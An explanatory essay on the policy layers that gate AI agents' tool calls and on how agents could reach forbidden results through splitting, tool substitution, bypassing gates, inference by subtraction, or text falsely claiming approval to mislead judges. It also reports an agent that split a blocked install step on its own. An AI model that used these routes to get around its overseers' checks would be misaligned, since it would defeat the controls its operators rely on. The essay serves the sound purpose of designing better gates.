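# How capable AI agents might route around policy layers they can observe

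## Agents, policy layers and the ways around them

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop and acting through tools, such as a shell that executes commands on a computer, a web browser or a payment service. A person can ignore bad advice from a chatbot, but an agent's mistake can delete files or move money before anyone has a chance to stop it. Many companies therefore put a policy layer between the agent and its tools. This layer is software outside the model that checks each proposed action against rules before the action takes effect. The gate is the part of the layer that allows, blocks or rewrites a single action.

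The rules in a policy layer describe actions, while the people who write them usually care about results. A firm that wants to keep its price list confidential may forbid emailing attachments to outsiders, but the list can still get out in other ways. An agent that can read the rules, or infer them from refusals, might therefore use permitted steps to reach the result the rules were meant to prevent.

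### How a gate handles a tool call

A language model only produces text. The program that runs it, called the host, sends it the conversation so far, and the model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The host executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop, in which the gate sits between the model's reply and the execution.

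Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives an example of a blocked command. A user has installed a small script, called a hook, that Claude Code runs before certain shell commands. Claude Code passes the proposed command to the script, which finds a forbidden pattern and returns a decision to deny. Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. If the script had found nothing, the call would have gone on to the ordinary permission rules, because a hook that returns no decision does not approve the call. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules. The first match decides, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule.

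When the policy layer allows a tool call, the tool runs and its output goes back to the model. When it blocks the call, the tool doesn't run and the model receives a text message instead of the output. Lian and colleagues read the source code of three hosts (the OpenAI Agents SDK, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI) and found that all three return a refusal in the same form as an ordinary tool error. The model can tell a blocked call from a failed disk only by the wording of the message. This is awkward because trying another way is the right response to a failed disk. After a refusal, the agent still has its task and its other tools, and it has learned something about the policy layer.

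Some gates contain a judge, a second model that decides questions fixed rules cannot, such as whether a text contains private data. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent usually responds to a block by finding a safer way to proceed or asking the user, and the product falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Looking for another route after a refusal is therefore part of the design, and often what the user wants.

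Anthropic also compared the judge with 1,053 paid testers by slipping one dangerous command into their permission prompts. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The safety company Apollo Research built synthetic attacks to get past the judge. After Anthropic hardened the judge, its miss rate on these attacks (the share of forbidden actions it let through) fell from 12% to 7%. It is hard to infer the miss rate in ordinary use from the 7% figure, because the attacks were harsher than normal traffic but Anthropic had hardened the judge against some of them.

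### Rules in the prompt and trained refusals

People also use the word "guardrail" for rules that an operator writes into the prompt ("never touch the production database") and for training that makes a model refuse certain requests. Both influence what the model proposes, but neither stops a call once the model has made it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same distinction, saying that prompts, classifiers and training "shape only what the agent tends to do", whereas limits on the environment determine what it can reach. A judge inside a gate doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it can block a call, as a fixed rule can, but its verdicts are probabilistic, like the agent's own behaviour.

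A model's tendency to resist planted instructions can be strong. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of such instructions from the testing firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. With a hundred attempts, each adapted to the earlier ones, the figure was 5 to 6%.

Much of the published evidence on agents and rules concerns prompts and trained refusals, and it does not transfer directly to gates. If a series of innocent-looking questions gets a model to help with something it should have refused, the model has failed to detect their purpose. But a gate may be working exactly as written when it passes a series of innocent-looking commands. A refusal in text also does not guarantee safe tool use; Lian and colleagues cite work in which a request that a model had refused still led to unsafe tool calls.

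### What a reference monitor requires

The standard for software in the gate's position dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel that assumed a malicious user with legitimate access to the machine and freedom to run programs on it. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It set three requirements:

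- The mechanism must be tamper-proof. Otherwise an attacker changes the mechanism, and its verdicts are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be verifiable, which for Anderson meant small enough for complete analysis and testing. Without that, nobody has grounds for certifying that it works in all cases.

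Anderson applied the requirements to a mainframe of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not count as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse. Testers had also broken into it repeatedly, so it was not tamper-proof.

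*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that rules in a prompt meet none of the three requirements. The rules reach the model in the same stream of text as web pages, files and tool results, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart.

Gates outside the model do better, but current coding agents often fail to invoke them on every action. Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found access checks in individual tools instead of around the whole process, so a file write refused by the file tool could go through the shell. Claude Code has a sandbox enforced by the operating system, but it is off by default and, according to Anthropic's documentation, covers only shell commands. The file tools, external tool servers and hooks run outside it. The University of Vermont warns that a control over one path to a file does not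 automatically cover another. Anthropic's remedy is to run the entire agent process inside a container or virtual machine.

*Kairos* and *AgentKernel*, two proposals for new architectures, find the same weakness more widely. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes current protections as optional libraries that an agent framework can skip. *Kairos* (2026) objects that a monitor placed where the host dispatches tool calls receives only the actions an agent declares, which can be as vague as "run this script" even though the script may do many things. *Tether* (2026) therefore traces a command's requests to the operating system to work out what it did. All three papers argue for their own designs, but the complaint matches what Li and colleagues measured.

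Any gate that runs on the agent's own machine with the agent's own rights is hard to make tamper-proof. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) are frank about this weakness in their company's gate, which is a hook of this kind. An agent with shell access can edit the configuration that installs the hook, and nothing in the gate prevents it. Signed records would reveal later changes to the log, but they would not stop an agent from switching the gate off. Taneja and Weber claim that the gate fully meets the "always invoked" requirement and partly meets the "tamper-proof" one. The first claim looks generous, since they also concede that an agent could call a tool by a path the hook does not cover.

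A policy layer must also be verifiable. A language-model judge isn't, because nobody can test it on every input. A pattern-matching gate is small enough to test, but it can perform poorly. When Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in eight ways that left their effect unchanged, their gate classified 52% correctly, averaged over the eight techniques. *Agenra* (2026) and Tether are stricter and write their decision logic in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Such a proof covers the gate's verdicts, but those verdicts bind the agent only if every effect passes through the gate first. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) attaches this condition to its own guarantees.

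### Splitting, substitution and bypass

Suppose a company's purchasing system requires a manager's approval for anything over $500. An employee who wants a $900 desk orders the top on Monday and the legs on Tuesday, at $450 each. This is splitting, also called decomposition, in which someone reaches a forbidden result through several actions that are each permitted. The system also rejects the company card at restaurants, so the employee buys the team lunch at a supermarket deli counter. This is substitution, the use of one permitted action that the rule's author did not think of. Paying for the lunch from petty cash, which the purchasing system does not monitor, would be a bypass. A bypass means acting through a route the policy layer does not check, or disabling the layer.

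Splitting a forbidden operation across several actions works against a per-action gate, which checks each action without any record of earlier ones, because no single action contains what the rule forbids. Taneja and Weber included three test cases that spread a dangerous operation over several commands, and their gate detected none of them. They don't expect better patterns to help, because the danger exists only in the trace, the sequence of actions the agent has carried out. A stateful gate, which bases its decisions on a record of earlier actions, at least has the information needed to detect splitting.

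Memory alone does not stop an agent from substituting one tool for another. *Agenra* notes that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy. Lian and colleagues call the change that a policy is meant to govern an *effect*, and a tool call that produces the change a *path*. Several tools can put the same file in the same folder, so a rule written for only one of them leaves the effect available through the others. A single permitted route can also allow effects that the policy was meant to prevent. After an attacker's instructions caused a user's files to be taken through an approved network destination, Anthropic came to regard each approved destination as permission for everything reachable there.

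In substitution, the agent turns to a second tool and the gate allows the call because no rule covers it, whereas in a bypass the call never reaches a gate. Lian and colleagues call their finding "authorization bypass", but the host checked and allowed every call that ran, so it is substitution in the terms used here.

Splitting and substitution are harder problems than bypass and are the main concern here. A gate that met Anderson's requirements would prevent bypass. Splitting and substitution can still work against a flawless gate because its rules permit every step, and there are some rules that no gate on actions can enforce.

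### What the agent can observe

At one extreme, the agent reads the rules. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users can keep permission settings under version control with the rest of a project. An agent working on the project can normally open its files, including these settings. Anyone can read many of these policies. Lian and colleagues, for example, collected Gemini CLI policy files from 108 public code repositories.

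An agent that hasn't been given the rules may still see refusals, and how much it learns from them depends on their wording. For instance, when Claude Code's sandbox blocks a network connection, the result names the blocked host. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, argues that a refusal conveys information even when the protected data isn't released. A refused read can reveal that a record exists, and a series of probes, some allowed and some refused, can map what a system protects. Chinaei tested a defence on three constructed scenarios, which show that the leak is possible but not how often it would occur.

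At the other extreme, the agent observes neither rules nor refusals. A Claude Code rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context, so the agent has no call to attempt and gets no refusal. A narrower rule leaves the tool visible and blocks only matching calls. In the original design of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, the whole agent loop ran inside a virtual machine "with no awareness it was sandboxed".

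An agent that knows nothing about a policy layer can still reach a forbidden result by luck, if the first tool it picks isn't covered by a rule. An experiment meant to show that observation causes workarounds therefore needs a comparison group of agents that haven't observed the layer. An agent's knowledge can also change during a session, since an agent that starts out knowing nothing about the layer learns something from its first refusal.

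### Where the forbidden goal comes from

Anthropic sorts the risks of agents by origin, and the same division works for forbidden goals. The goal may come from a user who is malicious or just impatient with a check. It may come from an attacker who plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read, which is known as prompt injection. In the third case, nobody wants the forbidden result, but something blocks the agent's allowed task and the agent finishes it anyway. Anthropic expects that, as models improve, they will make fewer plain mistakes of this last kind but get better at reaching a goal by unexpected paths, "often by routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down".

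Taneja and Weber recorded a mild case. Their agent was following ordinary, single-command installation instructions. When the command failed, the agent split the step into stages, a form their gate cannot detect. Nobody had asked it to evade anything, and it then inspected what it had downloaded, so the episode did no harm.

A gate on actions should work the same way whether a forbidden call originates with an attacker or with the agent, and Agenra is intended to block such calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. But the source affects what an experiment can measure. An experiment in which an attacker designs the steps tests whether a deliberate attempt can beat the gate, but provides little evidence of how often an agent with an honest task would make one. Experiments without an attacker, like those of Lian and colleagues, also measure how inclined the agent is to try.

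Saying that an agent "learns to" route around a gate can also mean two things. The agent may learn during training, when a developer rewards the model for finishing tasks over many attempts and its weights change so that it habitually works around obstacles. That habit can carry over to gates it has never encountered. Or the agent may work out a route within a single task, from the rules or refusals it encounters there, without any change to its weights. Tests on finished models can show learning within a task, but showing that the habit came from training requires comparing models before and after training.

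Training could plausibly instil the habit. Lian and colleagues point to a benchmark of recovery from tool failures in which some failures are access errors and switching to an equivalent tool counts as the correct answer. Training a model to score well on such a benchmark would reward it for working around access errors, whether a fault or a rule caused them.

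## What a gate on actions can enforce

A company gives an agent a payment tool with a gate in front of it. The gate allows any transfer of up to 1,000, but the company wants no recipient to get more than 5,000 in a day. The agent sends one supplier 900 ten times in one day. The gate allows every transfer because each is under its limit, and the supplier receives 9,000.

The owner can prevent this kind of splitting by having the gate keep a running total of transfers to each recipient. Five transfers bring the supplier's total to 4,500, and the gate blocks the sixth because it would bring the total to 5,400. The agent can still send the last 500, which the owner doesn't mind. Computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which other rules a gate can enforce, and much of that work is older than language models.

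### Safety properties

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program one step at a time and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and reference monitors both work this way. Such a monitor has only the steps taken so far to go on. It can't predict later steps, and it can't tell what the program would have done with different inputs. Schneider showed that this puts three conditions on any policy it can enforce:

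- The policy has to judge each run of the program on its own, because the monitor has no way to compare one run with the others that were possible.
- Once a partial run breaks the policy, every continuation of it has to count as a violation too. The monitor can't let a bad run continue in the hope that later steps will put it right, because the program might stop before then.
- Every violation has to show after a finite number of steps. Otherwise there is no moment at which the monitor could step in.

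A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, a term Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977 for rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". The bad thing need not be dangerous. Formally, a policy is a set P of allowed runs. It is a safety property if every run x outside P begins with a bad prefix, a finite series of steps that no continuation can turn into an allowed run. In symbols, if x ∉ P, there is a number n such that x₁x₂…xₙy ∉ P for every continuation y.

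The daily limit is a safety property. Six transfers of 900 to one supplier on one day contain a bad prefix, because nothing the agent does afterwards changes how much it sent that day. "Every invoice eventually gets paid" is not a safety property, because no finite trace can prove a violation. However long an invoice has been waiting, the agent might still pay it tomorrow. Schneider gives a similar example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can't force the seller to deliver the service, even if it blocks every other action.

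Schneider describes the monitor as a security automaton, a set of states with a list of the moves allowed from each. One of the paper's examples, a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file, needs only two states. In the starting state the program may do anything, and reading a file takes the automaton to the second state. That state has no move for sending a message, so the monitor stops a program that tries to send one. An automaton for the daily limit works the same way but has many more states, one for each combination of running totals.

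Monitors still cannot enforce some safety properties. A rule that nobody waits more than thirty seconds for a shared printer has clear bad prefixes, but a monitor can only stop the program, which does not stop the clock. Schneider's monitor ends the run at a violation, whereas an agent's gate usually returns an error and lets the agent continue. According to Schneider, letting monitors respond this way does not change which policies they can enforce.

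### Holding actions back

In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described monitors that can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones, as well as stop the program. Their *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) worked out how much more a monitor can enforce with these extra options. It required a monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever reaches the outside world obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that the monitor leaves a program alone if it already obeys. Without the transparency requirement, the problem would be trivial, because a monitor could satisfy any safety policy by blocking everything.

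Suppose the owner now wants a manager to confirm every payment at some point. This requirement is not a safety property, since an unconfirmed payment might be confirmed later. An edit automaton can still enforce it by reporting the payment to the agent as complete while holding it in a queue. It releases the payment only when the manager confirms it. Databases handle transactions similarly, collecting changes and making them visible only when the transaction is complete.

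Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique works for what they call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do, so it may fall out of compliance as long as it always returns. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are many rules that require something to happen eventually.

If a program can have several files open at once, the technique fails for a rule that the program must eventually close every file it opens. The program could always open the next file before closing the previous one. It would eventually close every file, but at least one would always be open, so the monitor could never release anything.

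The bigger problem for agents is that a monitor can't fake every action. Ligatti and colleagues use email as their example. If the program needs a reply before it can continue, the monitor has to send the message and can't take it back. Many of an agent's tool calls are like this. If the monitor fakes a payment to a supplier, the agent may check the bank balance and see that no money has left the account.

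### Gates on irreversible actions

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) addresses this question for AI agents. Ray's gate must allow, block or replace each action before it takes effect, and an action cannot be undone afterwards. As before, the gate must be sound, meaning it stops every violation, and transparent, meaning it does not interfere with an agent that obeys the policy.

Ray proved that such a gate can enforce a policy exactly when two things are true. The policy has to be a safety property, and the gate's memory has to be able to recognise the policy's good prefixes, the partial traces that do not yet contain a violation. (The theorem sets aside the policy that forbids everything.)

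These two conditions are enough because the gate can follow the trace as it grows and refuse an action only if it would turn a good prefix into a bad one. The other half of the proof shows that no gate can enforce a policy that isn't a safety property. Any such policy forbids some run that never produces a bad prefix, so at each step of that run, the trace so far could still turn into a compliant one. A transparent gate must not interfere with compliant runs, so it has to allow every step, and so the whole forbidden run. Ray shows that neither adding randomness to the gate's decisions nor letting it replace actions helps.

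Ray's gate therefore can't enforce the rule that every payment must eventually get a confirmation. If the gate allows a payment and the confirmation never comes, it has let a violation through. If it blocks the payment, it may have interfered with an agent whose manager was about to confirm. The company can solve this by changing the payment service to hold each transfer until someone releases it. The owner can then replace the old rule with "never release a transfer before its confirmation", which is a safety property that a gate on the release step can enforce.

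Ray's guarantee covers any sequence of proposals, including those the agent chooses in response to the gate's earlier decisions. Even if an agent knew the daily limit and the current total and tried as often as it liked, it couldn't send the supplier more than 5,000 through that gate. Keeping the rules secret wouldn't strengthen this guarantee. Knowing the rules helps an agent when they fall short of what the owner wants, or when one of Ray's assumptions fails.

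Ray's proof also leaves open how an agent behaves after a block, which Ray studied separately in experiments.

### How much the gate has to remember

The original gate, with its limit of 1,000 per transfer, keeps no record of earlier transfers. Lowering that limit to 100 wouldn't enforce the daily limit of 5,000, because the agent could still exceed it with 51 transfers instead of six. If a gate without memory allows a transfer once, it will allow the same transfer again, so it can guarantee the daily limit only by blocking all transfers. Schneider notes more generally that a monitor can always enforce a policy by enforcing a stricter one, but this forbids runs that the original policy allows.

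A monitor can keep a partial history of actions. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) studies monitors that record which actions have happened but not their order. These monitors can enforce some well-known rules, such as a "Chinese Wall" policy, which bars a consultant who has opened one bank's files from opening those of a competing bank. The monitor only needs a record of which files the consultant has opened.

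Fong proved that such monitors are weaker than those with a full history, using a policy on four actions that allows only the sequences *abcd* and *badc* and their beginnings. The monitor records which actions have occurred but not their order, so it can't distinguish *ab* from *ba*. Since it has to allow *c* after *ab* and *d* after *ba*, it must allow both actions in either case, and it therefore accepts the forbidden sequence *abdc*.

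Fong's type of monitor would also fail on the transfers. It stores each distinct action only once, so ten identical transfers of 900 leave the same record as one. If each transfer had its own reference number, the monitor would store ten entries and could add them up. What a gate can enforce therefore depends on which details it records as well as how far back its record goes.

For the daily limit, Ray's gate needs a separate counter for each recipient on each day, so it never has to reset one. The date has to come from a clock the agent can't change, because otherwise the agent could start a new day whenever it reached the limit. The owner can also keep the limit of 1,000 per transfer. Schneider showed that monitors used together enforce all of their policies.

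A gate with enough memory can still have too narrow a rule. If it totals payments by account number and the supplier has two accounts, the agent can send 5,000 to each. The gate has enforced its rule, but the owner meant to limit the total paid to each supplier. To enforce that limit, the gate needs a reliable list of which accounts belong to whom. As with the first gate, splitting works because the rule allows a combination of steps that the owner wanted to prevent. Splitting stops working once the rule describes the forbidden result itself and the gate can remember enough to apply it.

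According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), runtime monitors for agents give guarantees for only one step or a few steps ahead. Most systems check that individual actions are safe, and the survey found none that reliably extends this to whole tasks at scale. Some newer designs, such as *LEANGUARD* (2026), also take into account earlier actions and the state of the company's database.

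### Checking the rules in advance

An owner with a long list of rules would like help checking them. A basic test is whether a rule set can ever block anything, since one that can't probably contains a mistake. Ray proved that no software can answer this for every rule set if the rule language is rich enough. A language is rich enough if its rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is at zero.

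The proof relies on a classic result that a simple machine with two such counters can carry out any computation, and that no general method can determine whether it will ever halt. Ray shows how to turn any such machine into a rule set that carries out one of the machine's instructions each time the agent acts, and blocks the agent if the machine reaches its halt instruction. Software that could always determine whether a rule set ever blocks anything could therefore also determine whether any such machine halts, which is impossible. Checking whether two rule sets allow the same things is no easier, because comparing a rule set with one that allows everything would show whether it ever blocks anything.

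The gate will still block the right actions, because it only has to carry out one instruction for each. But the owner can't always find out in advance what the rules will do.

Ray also describes a more limited rule language in which the question does have an answer. Its counters can only go up, and counters for different recipients can't affect each other. Each test compares a single counter, with or without the proposed action's amount added, to a fixed number. This language can express the daily limit and rules such as "log in before opening files" and "send nothing after the user has revoked access". According to Ray, the caps and rate limits used in practice rely on counters of this kind.

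Two simplifications make these rules checkable. First, a counter with a limit of 5,000 can stop at 5,001, because it never decreases and all higher values have the same effect. If amounts are whole numbers, that leaves 5,002 possible values instead of infinitely many. Second, the checker needs to look at only one recipient. Recipients don't affect each other, so if the agent can trigger a block with a thousand of them, it can do so with one. Ray proved that the remaining problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly not in a reasonable time.

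Even ordinary rules can fall outside Ray's restricted language. For example, "Refunds to a customer may not exceed what the customer has paid" compares two running totals, which the language does not permit. A gate could still enforce this rule, but the owner would lose the guarantee that software can check it in advance.

### Actions the gate doesn't cover

Everything so far assumes that the gate checks every relevant action. Schneider points out that ensuring this takes a lot of work. The automaton that forbids sending after reading is correct only if somebody has identified every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The daily limit has the same weakness. If the agent can also pay the supplier with a company card that nobody has connected to the counter, the total will be wrong. The gaps that Li and colleagues found in coding agents are of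 this kind.

A gate can observe some relevant actions but not control them. Basin and colleagues (2012) extended Schneider's theory to cover this case by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Suppose someone in the accounts department pays the same supplier by hand. If the gate can read the bank statement, it can add the payment to its total and block the agent's later transfers. But if the agent has already sent 4,500 and the accounts department then sends 4,800, the supplier has received too much, and no gate on the agent could have prevented it.

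### Questions that need a judge

Ray's theorem also assumes that the gate evaluates every condition in its rules correctly. This is realistic for transfers, because the amount and recipient are part of the tool call, but much less so for a rule against emailing personal data to outsiders, which needs a judge. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) calls gates that rely on a judge "neural" guardrails and those that apply fixed rules "symbolic" ones. Because a judge's verdicts are probabilistic, a neural guardrail can make violations rarer but can't rule them out.

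A judge can miss violations or block allowed actions. Making it stricter reduces misses but increases wrongful blocks. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, to show that for any given miss rate there is a lowest possible rate of wrongful blocks, which no combination of judges can beat without more information about the action.

A gate that misses few attacks can also block many legitimate tasks. Ray had 23 models rate 132 short task descriptions, 97 of them legitimate and 35 the goals of attacks. In one test, Ray set the threshold for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to miss at most 10% of the attacks. The model missed about 1% but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. The models saw only the description of each task, so a judge with access to the whole conversation might do considerably better. Judges are also easy to mislead. When Ray added a short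 text falsely claiming prior approval, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven models in that test.

Even a low miss rate adds up if the agent keeps trying. If a judge misses a share β of forbidden actions and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of H attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^H. At 7%, the rate at which Apollo Research's attacks got past Anthropic's judge, the chance is about 20% for three attempts and 77% for twenty. That is a good reason to hand over to a person after a few blocks, as Claude Code does. In practice the errors won't be independent, because a judge will probably block an exact repeat of a request it has already blocked but may let a reworded version through.

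### Rules about what others can infer

Suppose the agent knows that the owner plans to drop the supplier and doesn't want the supplier to find out. On Monday the agent pays the supplier 900. Does the payment reveal anything about the plan?

Whether the supplier learns anything from a payment of 900 depends on what the agent would have paid without the plan. If it would have paid 900 anyway, the supplier learns nothing. If it would have paid 1,000, a supplier who knows the agent's habits can guess that something has changed. Both cases leave the same trace, a single transfer of 900, so a gate that checks only the trace can't tell them apart. More memory doesn't help, because the gate can't record what the agent would have paid in a run that never happened.

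This fails Schneider's first condition, that a policy must judge each run on its own. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of policies that fail this condition. An ordinary policy is a set of allowed traces, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, each described by all the traces it could produce. The paper's main example is noninterference, which requires that the actions of people with access to secrets make no difference to what everyone else observes. All the information-flow rules that Clarkson and Schneider examined were hyperproperties, but they don't claim that all such rules are, because there is no agreed definition of an information-flow rule.

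Blocking more of a system's actions never violates a safety property, but it can violate a hyperproperty such as secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the rule that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If a gate allows only the third option, the system always outputs the secret and breaks the rule, even though every output it produces was allowed before. Blocking can also cause a leak in practice because, as Chinaei points out, a refusal can itself reveal protected information.

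Another of their examples is a form of splitting. A system stores a secret in several shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and outputs one share per run. A gate that starts each session with an empty record can't prevent the secret from leaking this way, but one that keeps its record between sessions can treat them all as one long trace and refuse to release the last share. Clarkson and Schneider use a related idea to check systems before they run. They show that if a fixed number of runs, k, is always enough to expose a violation, one can check the rule as an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side.

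For rules such as noninterference, Schneider notes that monitors instead enforce a stricter policy that is within their power to enforce. One such policy forbids all messages after a file has been read. This stops the program from leaking the file in a message, but also from sending a harmless report. The owner with the secret plan could similarly have the gate allow only the amounts on invoices approved before the agent learned of the plan. The amounts would then reveal nothing about the plan, but the agent could not correct a mistake in an invoice.

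## How permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Owners who want to prevent splitting first have to find out which combinations of permitted steps lead to a forbidden result. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether software could do this for shared computers. They wanted to know whether a program could determine if a series of permitted commands could ever give a user a right they lacked, such as the right to read a file.

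### Rights that spread

Harrison and colleagues described a computer's protection as a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use, and each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing. Users can change the table only through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, makes a short series of changes, such as adding or deleting a right or creating a new row or column.

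Suppose a company's document system has three such commands. Anyone can create a project, and whoever creates it owns it. The owner can attach any file they are allowed to link to, and can read the project's attachments. The agent is allowed to link to the payroll file, because its reports sometimes have to mention the file, but it isn't allowed to read it. So it creates a project, attaches the payroll file and reads the attachment. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, and the system applied all three correctly.

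In the paper's terms, a right leaks when a command puts it in a cell that did not contain it before. Some leaks are harmless because owners share files on purpose, so someone checking for harmful leaks first removes the trusted users from the table. Checking whether a single command would leak a right is easy, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether any series of commands, however long, ends in a leak.

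Like Ray's proof about rule sets, theirs builds a computer out of the rules. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one cell at a time. In the access matrix, each cell of the tape becomes a user who owns the next one along. A right that the user has over itself represents the symbol in the cell, and another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each command carries out one move, and when the machine runs past the end of the tape, a command creates another user. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict this in every case, just as none can predict whether every one of Ray's machines halts. There is even a single fixed system whose leaks no algorithm can predict for every starting table.

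Some restricted systems do have an answer:

- If each command makes only one change, an algorithm can decide whether a right leaks. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a faulty assumption in the original analysis of this case and corrected it. Few real systems qualify, because even "create a file and own it" makes two changes.
- If no command can create anything, the table can't grow, so it has a finite number of possible states. The problem is then as hard as any in PSPACE, and a check might take far too long.
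- In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, the time needed for a check grows only in proportion to the system's size.

Banning deletion doesn't help. As Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes, the problem remains undecidable when rights can only accumulate.

As with Ray's rule sets, a gate can still block a forbidden result that nobody can predict, here by refusing the command that would let the agent read the payroll file. This works because the result would appear as an entry in a table that the gate can read, but forbidden results often appear elsewhere.

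### Totals that reveal a salary

Suppose a company lets its agent query a payroll database for totals, but only over groups of five or more people, to keep individual pay private. The agent asks for the total pay of the 12 staff in a department and gets 1,040,000. It then asks for the total for everyone except the newest engineer and gets 950,000, so the engineer earns 90,000. The rule allowed both queries, and neither answer contained the salary. The agent worked it out by subtraction, which needs no tool call, so a gate on tool calls can't block that step.

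*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) uses an invented database of 12 university employees to study the extent of this problem. One of them, Dodd, is the only woman among the computer science professors. Subtracting the other 11 employees' total salary of $179,000 from the $194,000 total for all 12 shows that Dodd earns $15,000. An obvious fix is to refuse questions about very large groups as well as very small ones. If the smallest permitted group has two people, the largest should have ten, so that every question also leaves out at least two.

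The repair fails because the questioner can compare two medium-sized groups. The five women in the database earn $90,000 in total, and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000. Both groups are within the limits, and the difference is again Dodd's $15,000. Denning and colleagues call the second group's description a tracker, meaning a description that lets the questioner work out an answer the database refuses to give.

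This tracker works only for Dodd, but another kind works for everyone. If the smallest permitted group has *k* people and the database has *n*, any group of between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people will do. In the example, the seven men are such a group. To find Dodd's pay, the questioner asks for two totals:

- men together with any female computer science professors: $119,000
- women together with any female computer science professors: $90,000

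Together, these groups count Dodd twice and everyone else once. The questioner can add the men's total to the women's to get the total for all staff, $194,000. Subtracting that from the sum of the two groups' totals leaves Dodd's $15,000. The questioner can use the same group of men to work out any other total that the database refuses to give.

Trackers are also easy to find. The paper cites work by Jan Schlörer on a medical database in which ten or fewer characteristics were enough to identify 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients. Someone who knew ten facts about a patient would need at most 1,024 queries to find a tracker for that patient.

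Stricter limits on group size hinder honest users more than they hinder a determined questioner. In the department of 12, a rule that each group must include at least five people and leave out at least five still permits groups of five, six and seven. The agent could ask about six people including the engineer, and then about the same group without the engineer. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot give exact totals for arbitrary groups and also keep every individual record completely secret.

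### Keeping a record of what someone has seen

The limits on group size fail because the database checks each question without considering earlier ones. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) criticized the access controls of the time for having "no notion of a history of information already given out". Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, therefore listed protection against cleverly chosen series of questions as a separate kind of safeguard from access control.

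Financial firms had been keeping such a history by other means, to stop their analysts from using one client's secrets to help a competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized this practice as a policy that Fong's monitors can enforce. The policy groups files by company, and companies into classes of competitors. An analyst may choose any one company in each class and open only that company's files.

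The rule prevents a bad combination by never letting one person have both parts. It has several costs:

- The firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in the largest class of competitors. Free choice can push the number higher. If five analysts cover five car makers and all happen to pick the same oil company, nobody is left to work on its rival.
- Information can get around the wall through shared files. One analyst copies an oil company's secrets into a bank's file, and a second analyst, who works for a rival oil company and the same bank, reads them there. Brewer and Nash blocked this with a rule on writing. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, pointed out that under this rule an analyst who has read two companies' files can no longer write anything at all.
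- Somebody has to say in advance which companies compete. The rule does nothing about two files that turn out to be revealing together but that nobody thought to put in the same class.

Sandhu's remedy was to apply the write restriction to each running program instead of to the person. An analyst could then work on the bank in one session and the oil company in another, and no single program could carry data between them. The read restriction still has to apply to the person. Brewer and Nash warned that if the system kept a separate history for each program, a user could open two competitors' files by using two programs. An agent that can hand work to copies of itself could get around the read restriction in the same way if each copy has its own record.

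Analysts can also read data about all companies once the firm has disguised it by removing anything that would identify a client. Brewer and Nash assumed that this disguise works and did not address the problem of inference. Trackers give some reason to doubt that assumption.

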